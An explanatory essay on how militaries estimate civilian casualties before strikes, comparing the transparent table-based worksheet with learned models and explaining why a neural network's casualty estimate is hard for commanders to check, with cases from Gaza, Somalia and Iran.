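# The black box problem in predicting civilian casualties: why commanders struggle to check a learned model's damage estimates

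## What a collateral damage estimate is and how the table-based method makes it

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian deaths and injuries, and the damage to civilian objects, that an attack may cause. A military staff prepares it before the attack for the commander, who has to approve, change or refuse the strike and is responsible for that decision. The commander typically sees a proposal that specifies a building, a point on it to aim at, a weapon and a time of day, along with a number such as six expected civilian casualties.

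Analysts in the United States and several allied forces produce the estimate with a table-based method, which consists of fixed steps, reference tables and a worksheet. A learned model, which is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data rather than a human author, can produce the same kind of estimate. Such a model may be a black box, meaning that its user can see the inputs and outputs but can't follow how the model gets from one to the other. Commanders can follow much of the table-based method, but not all of it, and that determines how much they lose by using a black box instead.

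### The legal test and the targeting cycle

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, accepts that an attack on a military target may harm civilians, but limits how much. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the limit. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), the French joint doctrine on the subject, reproduces the wording. Under the proportionality rule, whoever decides on an attack must refrain from it if they expect civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under the duty of precautions in attack, set out in the same article, armed forces must take constant care "to spare the civilian population, civilians and civilian objects", and those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target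 and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

The proportionality test compares the decision-maker's forecast of civilian harm with their forecast of military advantage. The collateral damage estimate covers only civilian harm, and no step of the method puts a figure on military advantage.

The estimate is one product of the targeting cycle. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of US briefing slides, divides the cycle into six phases. Commanders set objectives; staffs develop and rank targets; planners compare the available means of affecting each target; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result, including the harm to civilians. The estimate is made in the third phase, alongside "weaponeering", the choice of weapon, fuse and manner of delivery. By then, other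 people have nominated the target and intelligence agencies have vetted it.

### Five questions and five levels

The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), instruction 3160.01B of 11 December 2015. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), merged two directives of 2007, and a revision followed in 2012. Newer editions have since replaced the 2015 one. A Joint Staff notice of 2024 cites a 3160.01D of May 2021, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a 3160.01E of 31 July 2024. Details may well have changed since 2015, but the basic structure apparently has not, because the 2026 syllabus still takes students through the same five levels and a casualty worksheet.

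The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that somebody must answer before an attack. In paraphrase:

1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as toxic plumes within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
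5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher command?

The first question is more a precondition for the estimate than a part of it, because the analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target. Even a careful estimate is of little use if the target is wrong. In a footnote to this question, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say operational feedback indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

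The last question asks whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher command must approve the strike. The method answers only the second part, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff mention only that part when they explain which questions the final level of analysis answers. The commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive.

For most of the analysis, the analyst draws circles around the target and checks for civilian objects inside them. For each weapon, the reference tables give a "collateral effects radius", the distance beyond which the risk of harm falls below a fixed limit. This radius combines the reach of the weapon's main effects with the usual errors in locating the target and delivering the weapon. The ground inside the circle is the hazard area. If it contains no civilian object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high"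 and the analyst goes to the next level, where the circle is usually smaller because the attacker accepts more restrictions.

At level 1, the analyst uses a single radius for nearly every conventional US weapon, and asks whether the target also has a civilian use and whether hitting it could release something toxic or cause a flood. A strike that passes level 1 may use almost any weapon. Level 2 permits only precision-guided weapons. At level 3 the analyst looks up the particular warhead and fuse, and at level 4 the type of building nearby. With few exceptions, guided and air-dropped weapons at level 4 must also detonate underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. Each level gives the attacking force less freedom, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a balance between risk to civilians, risk to the mission and risk to their own forces.

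At the first three levels, "low" means a probability below 10 per cent that a standing, unprotected person at the edge of the circle suffers a serious wound. At level 4, the measure is damage to buildings instead, on the assumption that civilians are indoors and that collapsing structures cause most deaths there. The instruction defines this second limit inconsistently. One passage puts it at less than 1 per cent structural damage and another at less than a 1 per cent *probability* of structural damage, which is a different quantity. A commander would not learn of the discrepancy from hearing "level 4, low", but anyone with the text can find it.

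The French version makes it easier to see that what counts as "low" is a policy choice. CICDE describes a method fully interoperable with the American one, with the same five levels. The French defence staff decides what risk to civilians is acceptable, for example 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and may set it differently for each theatre of operations. That risk stays constant from level 1 to level 4, because every step that brings the weapon closer to civilians comes with a restriction to compensate. At level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and CICDE tells the decision-maker to be aware that the weapons *will* cause collateral damage. Under French doctrine, the higher the level, the more senior the person who may authorise the strike.

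Only level 5 estimates the number of casualties. A strike reaches level 5 if the earlier levels don't clear it, or immediately if the target belongs to a category that always needs a casualty estimate, such as a building with both military and civilian uses. So when a commander receives a casualty estimate, the strike is one of the harder cases.

Aircrew, forward observers or the controllers who direct air strikes make a quicker "field" estimate for fleeting targets, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and they want a certified analyst in the approval chain and a record for later review.

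### The casualty worksheet

At level 5 the analyst fills in one row of a worksheet for each building or open space that the weapon's effects would reach. Length times width times number of floors gives the total floor area. The analyst estimates what fraction of it lies inside the radius, to the nearest 5 per cent, and so gets the affected area. A population table then supplies a density for that kind of place (a house, a school, a hospital, a market hall) by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Last comes the casualty factor, the share of the people present who are likely to become casualties. The formula in the instruction is

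$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected area in square feet}}{1000} \times \text{people per 1,000 square feet} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The analyst adds up the rows separately for day, night and special events. Specialist agencies may add estimates of casualties from plumes or floods. The analyst also counts any known human shields who are being used against their will or without their knowledge, then rounds the total up to the next whole number.

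An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a two-storey building measures 20 metres by 20, which makes 800 square metres of floor, and half of it lies inside the radius. The affected area is 400 square metres. The population table gives 5 people per 100 square metres, so 20 people are present. With a casualty factor of 0.3 the estimate is

$$\frac{400}{100} \times 5 \times 0.3 = 6$$

The metric units and the 0.3 are also invented. The US worksheet allows only two casualty factors, 1.0 and 0.25, which would change the estimate of six to 20 or 5. For people indoors, the choice of factor depends mainly on distance. The factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. A difference of a metre or two in where a wall stands can therefore change the estimate fourfold. The rule is crude, but a commander who knows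 it can see that, and can ask how close the building is to the boundary between the two halves.

A commander can challenge the other factors in the same way, one at a time, without any training in ballistics. For example, if the commander asks why half the building counts as affected area, the analyst can show the circle on an image. The commander can then ask what happens if the aimpoint moves. If the move leaves only a quarter of the building inside the circle, the affected area drops to 200 square metres and the estimate drops to three.

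A commander's own knowledge probably matters most for the density figure. Five people per 100 square metres is a norm for a type of building, but the commander may know that displaced families moved into this one last week. If the density is now 15 people per 100 square metres, there are 60 people inside and the estimate rises to 18. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct analysts to use a ground commander's local information where it is better, but the refined estimate holds only as long as someone keeps observing the site. The separate columns for day and night also help, because a strike that looks unacceptable at one hour may look acceptable at another.

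Because the formula only multiplies, an error in one factor changes the estimate in the same proportion, so a density half the true figure gives half the true estimate. The commander can see which factor the result depends on most, ask where it came from, and have the analyst redo the calculation within minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intended this and call the method simple and repeatable. It works with or without software. The Joint Targeting School teaches it in five days. Students who take the practical exam with a calculator get 105 minutes instead of 90, and the lesson on automated tools comes after the exams and doesn't count towards the qualification. In principle, every qualified analyst can therefore redo the software's calculation by hand.

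The six casualties in the estimate can include both the injured and the dead, because US military usage counts both as casualties. The worksheet does not separate them. In the 2015 text, the estimate is used mainly for comparison with a casualty threshold, above which a strike needs higher approval. Defense Daily has reported that the Pentagon removed this threshold from its doctrine in 2018.

### What the method leaves out

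The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed and crews deliver them as planned, so the estimate leaves out malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and last-minute changes of tactics. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a strike sets off a hidden weapons store, because nobody can predict them consistently. The tables assume rolling ground and soft soil, and the effects can reach significantly further on flat open terrain. The instruction doesn't require an estimate of this kind for many guns and rockets that are fired directly at their targets.

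The most important gap for civilians is probably that the estimate leaves out people walking down the street and cars passing on the road unless their presence is predictable. CICDE likewise excludes civilians who suddenly appear near the target. This is reasonable, since an analyst cannot count people nobody expects. But the estimate then covers only the people the staff knows of or can infer from the type of building, and it can miss a crowd in the street outside.

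The Joint Chiefs of Staff also acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations have shown it to be a significant hazard to people. This known error tends to make the estimate too low. Rounding up the table values for the radius and using standard maximum population densities for each activity tend to make it too high. The worksheet cannot be used to determine whether these errors cancel out; that would require data on real strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no one should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count, and they warn analysts and commanders against treating the values as "ground truth".

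They also require the staff to tell the commander, on the graphic or aloud, about the assumptions and errors behind any measure meant to reduce the harm, and about the quality of the information it relies on. If the analyst has no imagery less than 90 days old, the staff must tell the commander about the additional risk.

The commander never sees the data and models behind the worksheet. The radii come from weapons tests, observations in combat and physics-based computer models. A specialist body, the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, turns these into the reference tables and keeps them on a password-protected page of the military's secret network. The analyst receives a single distance for each combination of weapon and fuse, without the test firings, the spread of their results or the simulation code. The same is largely true of the population tables, which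 the regional commands maintain with help from the intelligence agencies. A commander can object that a building holds more people than the table indicates, but can hardly dispute the physics.

The table-based method is therefore only partly transparent. The commander can examine the top layer of the estimate but has to trust an institution for the table values beneath it. That trust is easier to justify because the values are fixed. Every strike with the same warhead and fuse, under the same conditions, uses the same table entry. A known office is responsible for that entry, and an engineer with access can check it once for all those strikes.

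## What learned models predict, and what is known of their use

The casualty worksheet multiplies a head count by the share of those people whom the strike is likely to hurt. A learned model could estimate either number or predict the casualty count directly. Civilian researchers have built models for several parts of this calculation, so we know fairly well what data each would use and what it would learn to reproduce. Much less is known about which of them any military uses.

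### The parts of the estimate

In slightly more detail than the worksheet has room for, the forecast is

$$\text{expected casualties} = \sum_b n_b \sum_d p_b(d)\,h(d)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of people in building $b$, $p_b(d)$ is the probability that the strike leaves the building in damage state $d$, and $h(d)$ is the share of occupants whom that degree of damage kills or injures. Take the 20 people in the affected half of the earlier example building. Suppose the chances of light damage, heavy damage and collapse are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shares hurt are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 (all invented). Then

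$$20 \times (0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 5.9$$

which is about six, as before. But the longer version also reveals a one-in-five chance of collapse, in which 18 people would be hurt. The worksheet has no place for that.

Models that estimate how many people are in an area usually take satellite images, building outlines, roads and night-time lights as inputs, and are trained on census data. In *Disaggregating Census Data for Population Mapping Using Random Forests*, Stevens, Gaughan, Linard and colleagues (2015) trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the population density of census districts from such features. They then used its predictions for small grid cells to divide each district's known population among its cells, so the district totals match the census-day count. But the predictions reflect where people live in peacetime, and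 don't show who is at home at two in the afternoon or who fled last week. Phone records change by the hour and can fill some of that gap, though they count phones rather than people.

Models that predict how a structure responds to an explosion take the explosion's size and position and the surrounding geometry as inputs, and they are usually trained on the output of a physics simulation. Simulations of blast in confined spaces are slow, so engineers train neural networks to approximate them. *Prediction of blast loading in an internal environment using artificial neural networks* (Dennis, Pannell, Smyl and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for explosions inside rooms. About 90 per cent of the network's predictions on unseen cases fell within 10 per cent of the simulated value. This measures agreement with the simulation, not with a real explosion. The network also omits any effect that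 the simulation leaves out, such as flying debris, and it predicts the load on a wall, so a further step is needed to estimate damage to the building.

The share of people hurt at a given level of damage is probably the hardest part for a model to learn. The model would need records of strikes that include how many people were inside the building, what happened to each person and what happened to the building. Even for earthquakes, where investigators can usually reach the site, the US government's Hazus loss-estimation software uses fixed casualty rates for each type of building and degree of damage.

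A model could also check whether the scene has changed since the analyst made the estimate. It would train on pairs of images in which people have marked the differences, then compare two new images of the same place. The best-known open dataset for one version of this task, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt, Sajeev and colleagues, 2019), contains satellite images from before and after natural disasters. The images cover more than 850,000 buildings, which annotators graded from undamaged to destroyed. A model trained on them can learn to spot a collapsed roof, but it might not notice three extra cars outside a house, even though the cars may matter more for a collateral damage estimate.

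### One model from raw data to a casualty figure

A single model trained on the casualty counts of past strikes could skip these steps and estimate casualties directly from images, phone signals, the aimpoint and the weapon. One advantage is that it might pick up connections between head count and damage, which the formula above treats as separate. For example, people under bombardment may crowd into the sturdiest building on the street.

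Suitable outcome data for training a model to predict civilian harm is hard to find. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) report in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that they and their colleagues at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, have analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. Although this represents a lot of casework, it is a small training set. Because civilians were harmed in every incident, a model also could not learn from this set how often strikes harm nobody.

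Official counts may be worse training data. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, disputed that count. A model trained on the command's figures would predict almost no civilian casualties from strikes in Somalia.

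A single model also gives the commander less to question, whereas with separate models the commander can reject the head count and keep the blast estimate. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report by Arthur Holland Michel with ICRC observations, warns about this in decision-support systems, which is software that gives a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations. When one system merges steps that people used to take separately, the user may be left to judge only whether to rely on it. Separate models also carry risk if software passes their outputs along automatically. Holland Michel describes a chain in which one system identifies a threat, another plans the response and a third chooses the weapon, so an error in any of them can spread through the rest.

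### Target identification is a different task

Most public reporting on military AI is about choosing what to attack. A target-identification model uses sensor data or personal records to label an object or person, for example as a "military truck" or a "member of an armed group". It is trained on examples of trucks or people that have already been labelled. A casualty forecast instead estimates harm to people near the target.

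Errors in the two tasks also cause different kinds of harm. A wrong label can lead attackers to target civilians, and Lewis and Ilachinski attribute about half of the incidents they studied in Afghanistan to such misidentification. In the other half, the target was valid but civilians nearby were harmed, usually because the attackers had not expected them to be there. Better casualty forecasts could reduce only the second kind of harm.

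The two best-known Israeli systems in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender, identify targets and do not estimate numbers of civilians. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes the Gospel as a platform that produces potential targets, and Lavender as a tool that at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets based on their apparent links to Hamas.

The reported head count came from other software. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that a program estimated how many people had lived in each house before the war, using the building's size and a list of residents. The program then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half was thought to have left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. The officers said that,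 to save time, the army did not watch the houses to check these estimates. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (The New York Times, 2024) likewise described a simple statistical model that relied mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood, a measure that a network outage can distort.

Such a method can miscount the people in each house even when its total for the neighbourhood is correct. If ten houses have ten residents each, and the phone data correctly indicate that half the people have left, the program counts five people in every house. But if the 50 who stayed have gathered evenly in two of the houses, those two hold 25 people each and the other eight are empty. The program's estimate for each occupied house is then a fifth of the true figure.

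The Gaza reporting is good evidence that software supplied civilian head counts for strikes, but poor evidence that it was a black box. The software may not have been a learned model. As the officers described it, the last step was a multiplication, which a commander could redo on paper. If any part was opaque, it would be the step that converted phone signals into a share of people remaining.

### What Maven is known to do

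The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes algorithms that detect people, vehicles and other objects, at first in drone footage and later in satellite photos and other data. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, displays these detections together with other information. In 2022 a US Army corps used it to send Ukraine packages on potential targets. The corps sent 267 packages on its busiest day, and they often included a location, an elevation and a time.

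*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) also lists pattern-of-life analysis, the study of people's routines around a place, among the project's aims. This is the closest Maven seems to come to estimating who is present, but staff can study routines to find a fighter without counting the civilians nearby.

Neither Kraus nor Airwars describes a Maven function that forecasts casualties. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. US Central Command told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether a fatal strike in 2024 was among those that used AI. Holland Michel, drawing partly on interviews from 2021, wrote that militaries did not yet use modern machine learning widely in the decision-support roles closest to the use of force. This may be out of date, since Maven has spread much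 more widely since those interviews, but American analysts were still learning to fill in the casualty worksheet in 2026.

The public evidence for learned casualty estimation in combat is thin. These accounts describe a neighbourhood head count in Gaza that may not involve a learned model, and none confirms an American estimator. The published accuracy figures also concern targets, so they don't show how well a different model would count people in a building. Air Force Times, for example, reports that an Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its own confidence rating was 90 per cent.

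### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a study on whether military AI increases civilian harm. It starts from Manson's finding that Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table was calculated by division.

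| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | roughly 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled while strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

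The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker than the headline suggests. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference in rates at least this large roughly a quarter of the time.

The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a bigger role. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without any software.

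The longer record also suggests that Maven is not the main reason for the number of US strikes in Somalia. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes there in Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's four years. (Airwars counts alleged strikes, so its totals differ.) The number fell sharply under Biden even as Maven spread across the US military, including to the command responsible for Africa.

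It is also unclear how large a role Maven played in Somalia during the "after" period. Kraus reports that the special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. To show causation, researchers would need to identify those strikes and compare them with similar strikes carried out without Maven under the same rules.

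Shabibi's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better supported. The Intercept article concedes that the available cases do not allow firm conclusions about AI's role. Even a proven effect would be an effect of object detection, so little could be inferred from it about a model that forecasts casualties.

Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the detection was correct, but people misjudged what the vehicle was.

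### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. Hudson, in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites Iranian reports that the strike killed from 155 to more than 175 people, most of them students and teachers. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion at the time of his article.

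According to TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, Democratic legislators asked whether the military had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. Unnamed sources have instead blamed outdated target work done by humans. Hudson's statement that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran makes some involvement plausible, but it does not show whether Maven selected the building, displayed an old entry from a human-made list or only helped to schedule the mission.

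Both explanations concern how the school became a target, so Minab is not known to be a failure of casualty estimation. But misidentifying a building can also make the casualty estimate badly wrong, even if every later step works as designed. An analyst who believes a building is a barracks will look up the population density of a barracks, or give a model that label as an input.

### The case for using AI to reduce harm

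Some of Maven's supporters argue that better models would save civilians. Kraus quotes a team member who believed that AI on drone feeds would have prevented a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Kraus also quotes a Google engineer who objected that people who make such promises don't specify how. Lewis and Ilachinski's 2022 report does explain how, which makes it a more useful version of the argument.

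An existing collateral damage estimate describes the scene at one moment, and no standard tool checks whether the scene has changed before the attack. The estimate also relies on a standard statistical model of where civilians are, although war disrupts their routines. Families may hide in buildings during heavy fighting while the attacking force believes everyone has left.

Two of their main proposals address these faults. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before a strike, so they miss people who walk into the area. Software could monitor the wider scene and alert operators when someone enters it. It could also compare the images used for the estimate with recent ones and flag differences, such as additional vehicles beside a house. If the unnamed sources are right about Minab, a check for outdated information is at least the right kind of remedy.

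The other two proposals concern the target. Software could warn that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one analysts first identified, or it could recognise a red cross or red crescent that the crew has missed. Lewis and Ilachinski note that Australian forces have already run field experiments on recognising such symbols.

Each of the four produces an alert rather than a casualty figure, and a person can often check the alert by looking at an image. A commander can act on "there are now people in the courtyard" without understanding the network that detected them. The underlying technology can be the same as Maven's. Near Barisha, the detection of an unexpected vehicle led to an attack on it, whereas in the use Lewis and Ilachinski have in mind, a similar detection would be a reason to wait.

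Their evidence is mostly expert judgement. They matched 26 protective actions with 33 classes of AI application and judged which combinations looked useful, and they call the report a first step. They also doubted that militaries would adopt these uses, because they saw none choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Four years later, Kraus still considers the net effect of automated warfare on civilian deaths unclear.

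Lewis and Ilachinski also point out that nobody calibrates collateral damage models against the results of actual operations. A learned casualty estimator would need those results for both training and testing, and they may be getting scarcer. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

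## Why the model's reasoning cannot be read off

Suppose a staff did have a learned casualty estimator. The commander sees a building, an aimpoint and an estimate of six casualties, and asks why it is six. An analyst using the worksheet could point to a row and go through its factors, but with a learned model it's possible that nobody on the staff could answer. This might happen for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

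### Secrecy, lack of expertise and mismatch

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, describes three kinds of opacity in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Someone may deliberately conceal how a system works, the people looking at it may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or its operations may be so unlike human reasoning that even a knowledgeable person cannot understand them. Sullivan expects military systems to have all three. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* makes the same division, using civilian examples such as spam filters.

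Secrecy can be fixed by sharing the information. If a commander does not know which data the contractor used, or does not have access to the code, a clearance or a better contract would solve that, although the public would still see nothing.

Few commanders know what a weight in a neural network is, but they can learn through training or ask a specialist, as they already ask lawyers about the law and weapons experts about fuses.

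Some parts of the table-based method, such as the test firings behind a blast radius, are opaque only to people who lack access or training. An engineer with both can explain why the radius is 40 metres and not 60.

Suppose a commander has every clearance and a doctorate in machine learning, and can open the file that contains the neural network. Running the model again gives the same estimate of six casualties. The commander can print every intermediate result, but these are numbers without names, and none of them corresponds to "people on the ground floor" or "share of the building inside the radius". The commander can see every step of the calculation but not what the steps mean. Neither the clearance nor the doctorate reduces this mismatch between the model's calculation and the concepts a person would use to check it.

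Sullivan considers the mismatch the greatest challenge, for two reasons. Networks can have millions or billions of parameters, too many for anyone to feasibly trace a prediction through, and even a complete trace would not make sense to a human. The second reason matters more, because it also applies to networks small enough to trace. Researchers have worked out parts of some networks, so a scholar Sullivan quotes probably goes too far in holding that no amount of mathematical knowledge would make such models intelligible. But that research took long projects on a few narrow behaviours, and a commander's staff could not repeat it before a strike.

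### Degrees of opacity, and opaque systems with readable parts

A model can also be partly opaque. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, borrow a distinction between strong black boxes, which are completely opaque, and weak ones, which allow at least a loose ranking of their variables. With a weak black box, a commander's staff might know that phone signals count for more than the age of the building, and could ask whether the phone data are sound. They still wouldn't know how many people the model adds to its estimate for each phone.

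Kwik and Van Engers also distinguish a model's opacity from a system's. A system can contain several models, and its behaviour can be opaque even if a person can understand each model on its own. They write about physical weapons and exclude decision-support software, but the distinction applies equally to that software.

Simple rules can combine to give results that no single rule would lead anyone to expect. Take a model with three invented rules. The first counts two people for every active phone. The second labels a building a dwelling if it holds 15 people or more, and a store otherwise. The third puts casualties at 30 per cent of the people in a dwelling and 10 per cent of those in a store, perhaps because the stores in the data had sturdier walls. Eight phones give 16 people, a dwelling and 4.8 casualties. Seven phones give 14 people, a store and 1.4 casualties, so one phone fewer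 cuts the estimate by more than two thirds.

An analyst would find the jump quickly if the three rules were on one page. Finding it is harder if three contractors supply the rules, update them at different times and each know only their own. More access and expertise help in this case, at least while the parts are few and simple, but they help less if one of the parts is itself a network.

A system that keeps learning in the field is also harder to check, and Kwik and Van Engers mention this learning as a source of unpredictability. Unless someone saved a copy of the version that produced yesterday's estimate, an analyst who repeats the calculation today has to use the updated version and may get a different number.

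### From a formula to a network

The worksheet formula is the easiest case, because each factor has a name and a person chose the rule that combines them.

A single decision tree is easy to follow. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether there are more than five active phones and whether it is night, and each path through the tests ends in a prediction. But if a random forest averages 500 such trees and each applies ten tests, one head count depends on 5,000 test results. An analyst can read any one tree, but it contributes only one five-hundredth of the head count and other trees may test different things, so reading a few trees reveals little about how the forest reached its result.

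A neural network has no questions to read. Take a small one with 50 inputs, such as the number of active phones, the floor area and the hour, followed by two hidden layers of 100 units each and a single output, the number of people. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

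$$z_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ its weight in unit $j$, and $b_j$ the constant. The second layer does the same with the 100 results of the first, and the output is a weighted sum of the second layer plus a constant. The adjustable numbers come to

$$(50+1)\times 100 + (100+1)\times 100 + (100+1) = 15{,}301$$

Training sets all of them, by small repeated corrections that reduce the error on past examples. Nobody chooses any of them individually.

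The network's weights are hard to interpret because they have no labels and what each one contributes depends on the others. Their number alone is not the obstacle. At five seconds per multiplication, someone could work through this network by hand in about 21 hours. A population table with 15,301 entries would also be tedious, but an analyst could find the entry that matters by its label, such as "school, by day".

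One reason the model's reasoning cannot be read off is that its inputs interact. Suppose one unit in the network takes the number of phones, adds 10 if it is night, subtracts 12, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. With ten phones by day, the sum is −2, so the unit passes on zero, and an eleventh phone doesn't change that. At night the sum is 8, and an eleventh phone raises it to 9. The effect of the extra phone therefore depends on whether it is night. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the network can make the effect of any input depend on any of the others.

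For a given building and hour, some units output zero and the rest are active. As long as that pattern holds, the network is equivalent to a weighted sum of the 50 inputs, which an analyst could read. But several units may switch on or off for the next building, and a different weighted sum then applies. The network is in effect a very large collection of simple formulas, and its weights determine both the formulas and which inputs each one applies to.

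A unit in a network rarely stands for one thing. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft image classifier, explains that the same unit can respond to several unrelated patterns. A network can also spread one pattern over many units. A researcher who finds a unit that is active for crowded buildings therefore can't conclude that it responds only to crowded buildings, or that no other unit does.

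Satellite images are a plausible input for a head-count model. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) examined AlphaEarth, a model that condenses a year of satellite data for each ten-metre square of land into 64 numbers. The paper tested whether each number helped to tell each of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, from everything else. The median number was associated with 12 of the 20 groups. The threshold for an association was fairly low, a score of 0.65 where guessing gives 0.5, so many of these associations may be weak. Still, the results suggest that AlphaEarth does not have one number for water and another for cropland.

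Benson and colleagues also explain that if one of the 64 numbers goes with deciduous forest in the region where a model was trained but with irrigated fields elsewhere, the model may mistake the fields for forest. A head-count model could confuse houses and warehouses in the same way when used in a new city, and its output would not reveal the error.

### The phone outage

Suppose the small network has learned, in effect, that there are two people for every active phone, which is reasonable if that was true of the training data. One evening, ten phones are active in the building, so the model estimates that 20 people are inside. With a casualty factor of 0.3, it predicts six casualties.

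Then the local phone network fails. Two phones still connect, perhaps through a more distant mast. The model now counts four people, and the estimate drops to 1.2, although nobody has left the building.

If a formula produced the estimate, the analyst would see

$$\text{people} = 2 \times \text{active phones}$$

and a commander who knew about the outage would reject the count immediately. Even a commander who didn't know might ask why a building that held 20 people an hour ago now holds four. The formula doesn't prevent the error, but it shows where to look.

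In the network, no single weight states the ratio of two. The number of phones enters through 100 weights, one for each unit in the first layer. From there it reaches the output along 10,000 different paths, each of which passes through one unit in each layer. The effect of one more phone is the sum over those paths:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_{\text{phones},j}\; u_{jk}\; v_k$$

The sum includes only active units. Here $u_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ in the first layer to unit $k$ in the second, and $v_k$ is the weight from unit $k$ to the output. Some of the products are positive and some negative, and in this case they add up to 2. For another building, with other units active, they might add up to 1.4.

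An analyst who suspects the phone input can still find the ratio by experiment. Entering nine phones, then ten, then eleven would show the count rising by two each time. Some attribution methods, which estimate how much each input mattered, automate this kind of test. But the analyst has to think of running it, and an estimate of 1.2 casualties does not look suspicious. The test is also impossible if the contractor keeps the list of inputs secret and the analyst doesn't know that phones are on it. Disclosing the inputs is therefore worthwhile, even though the mismatch would remain.

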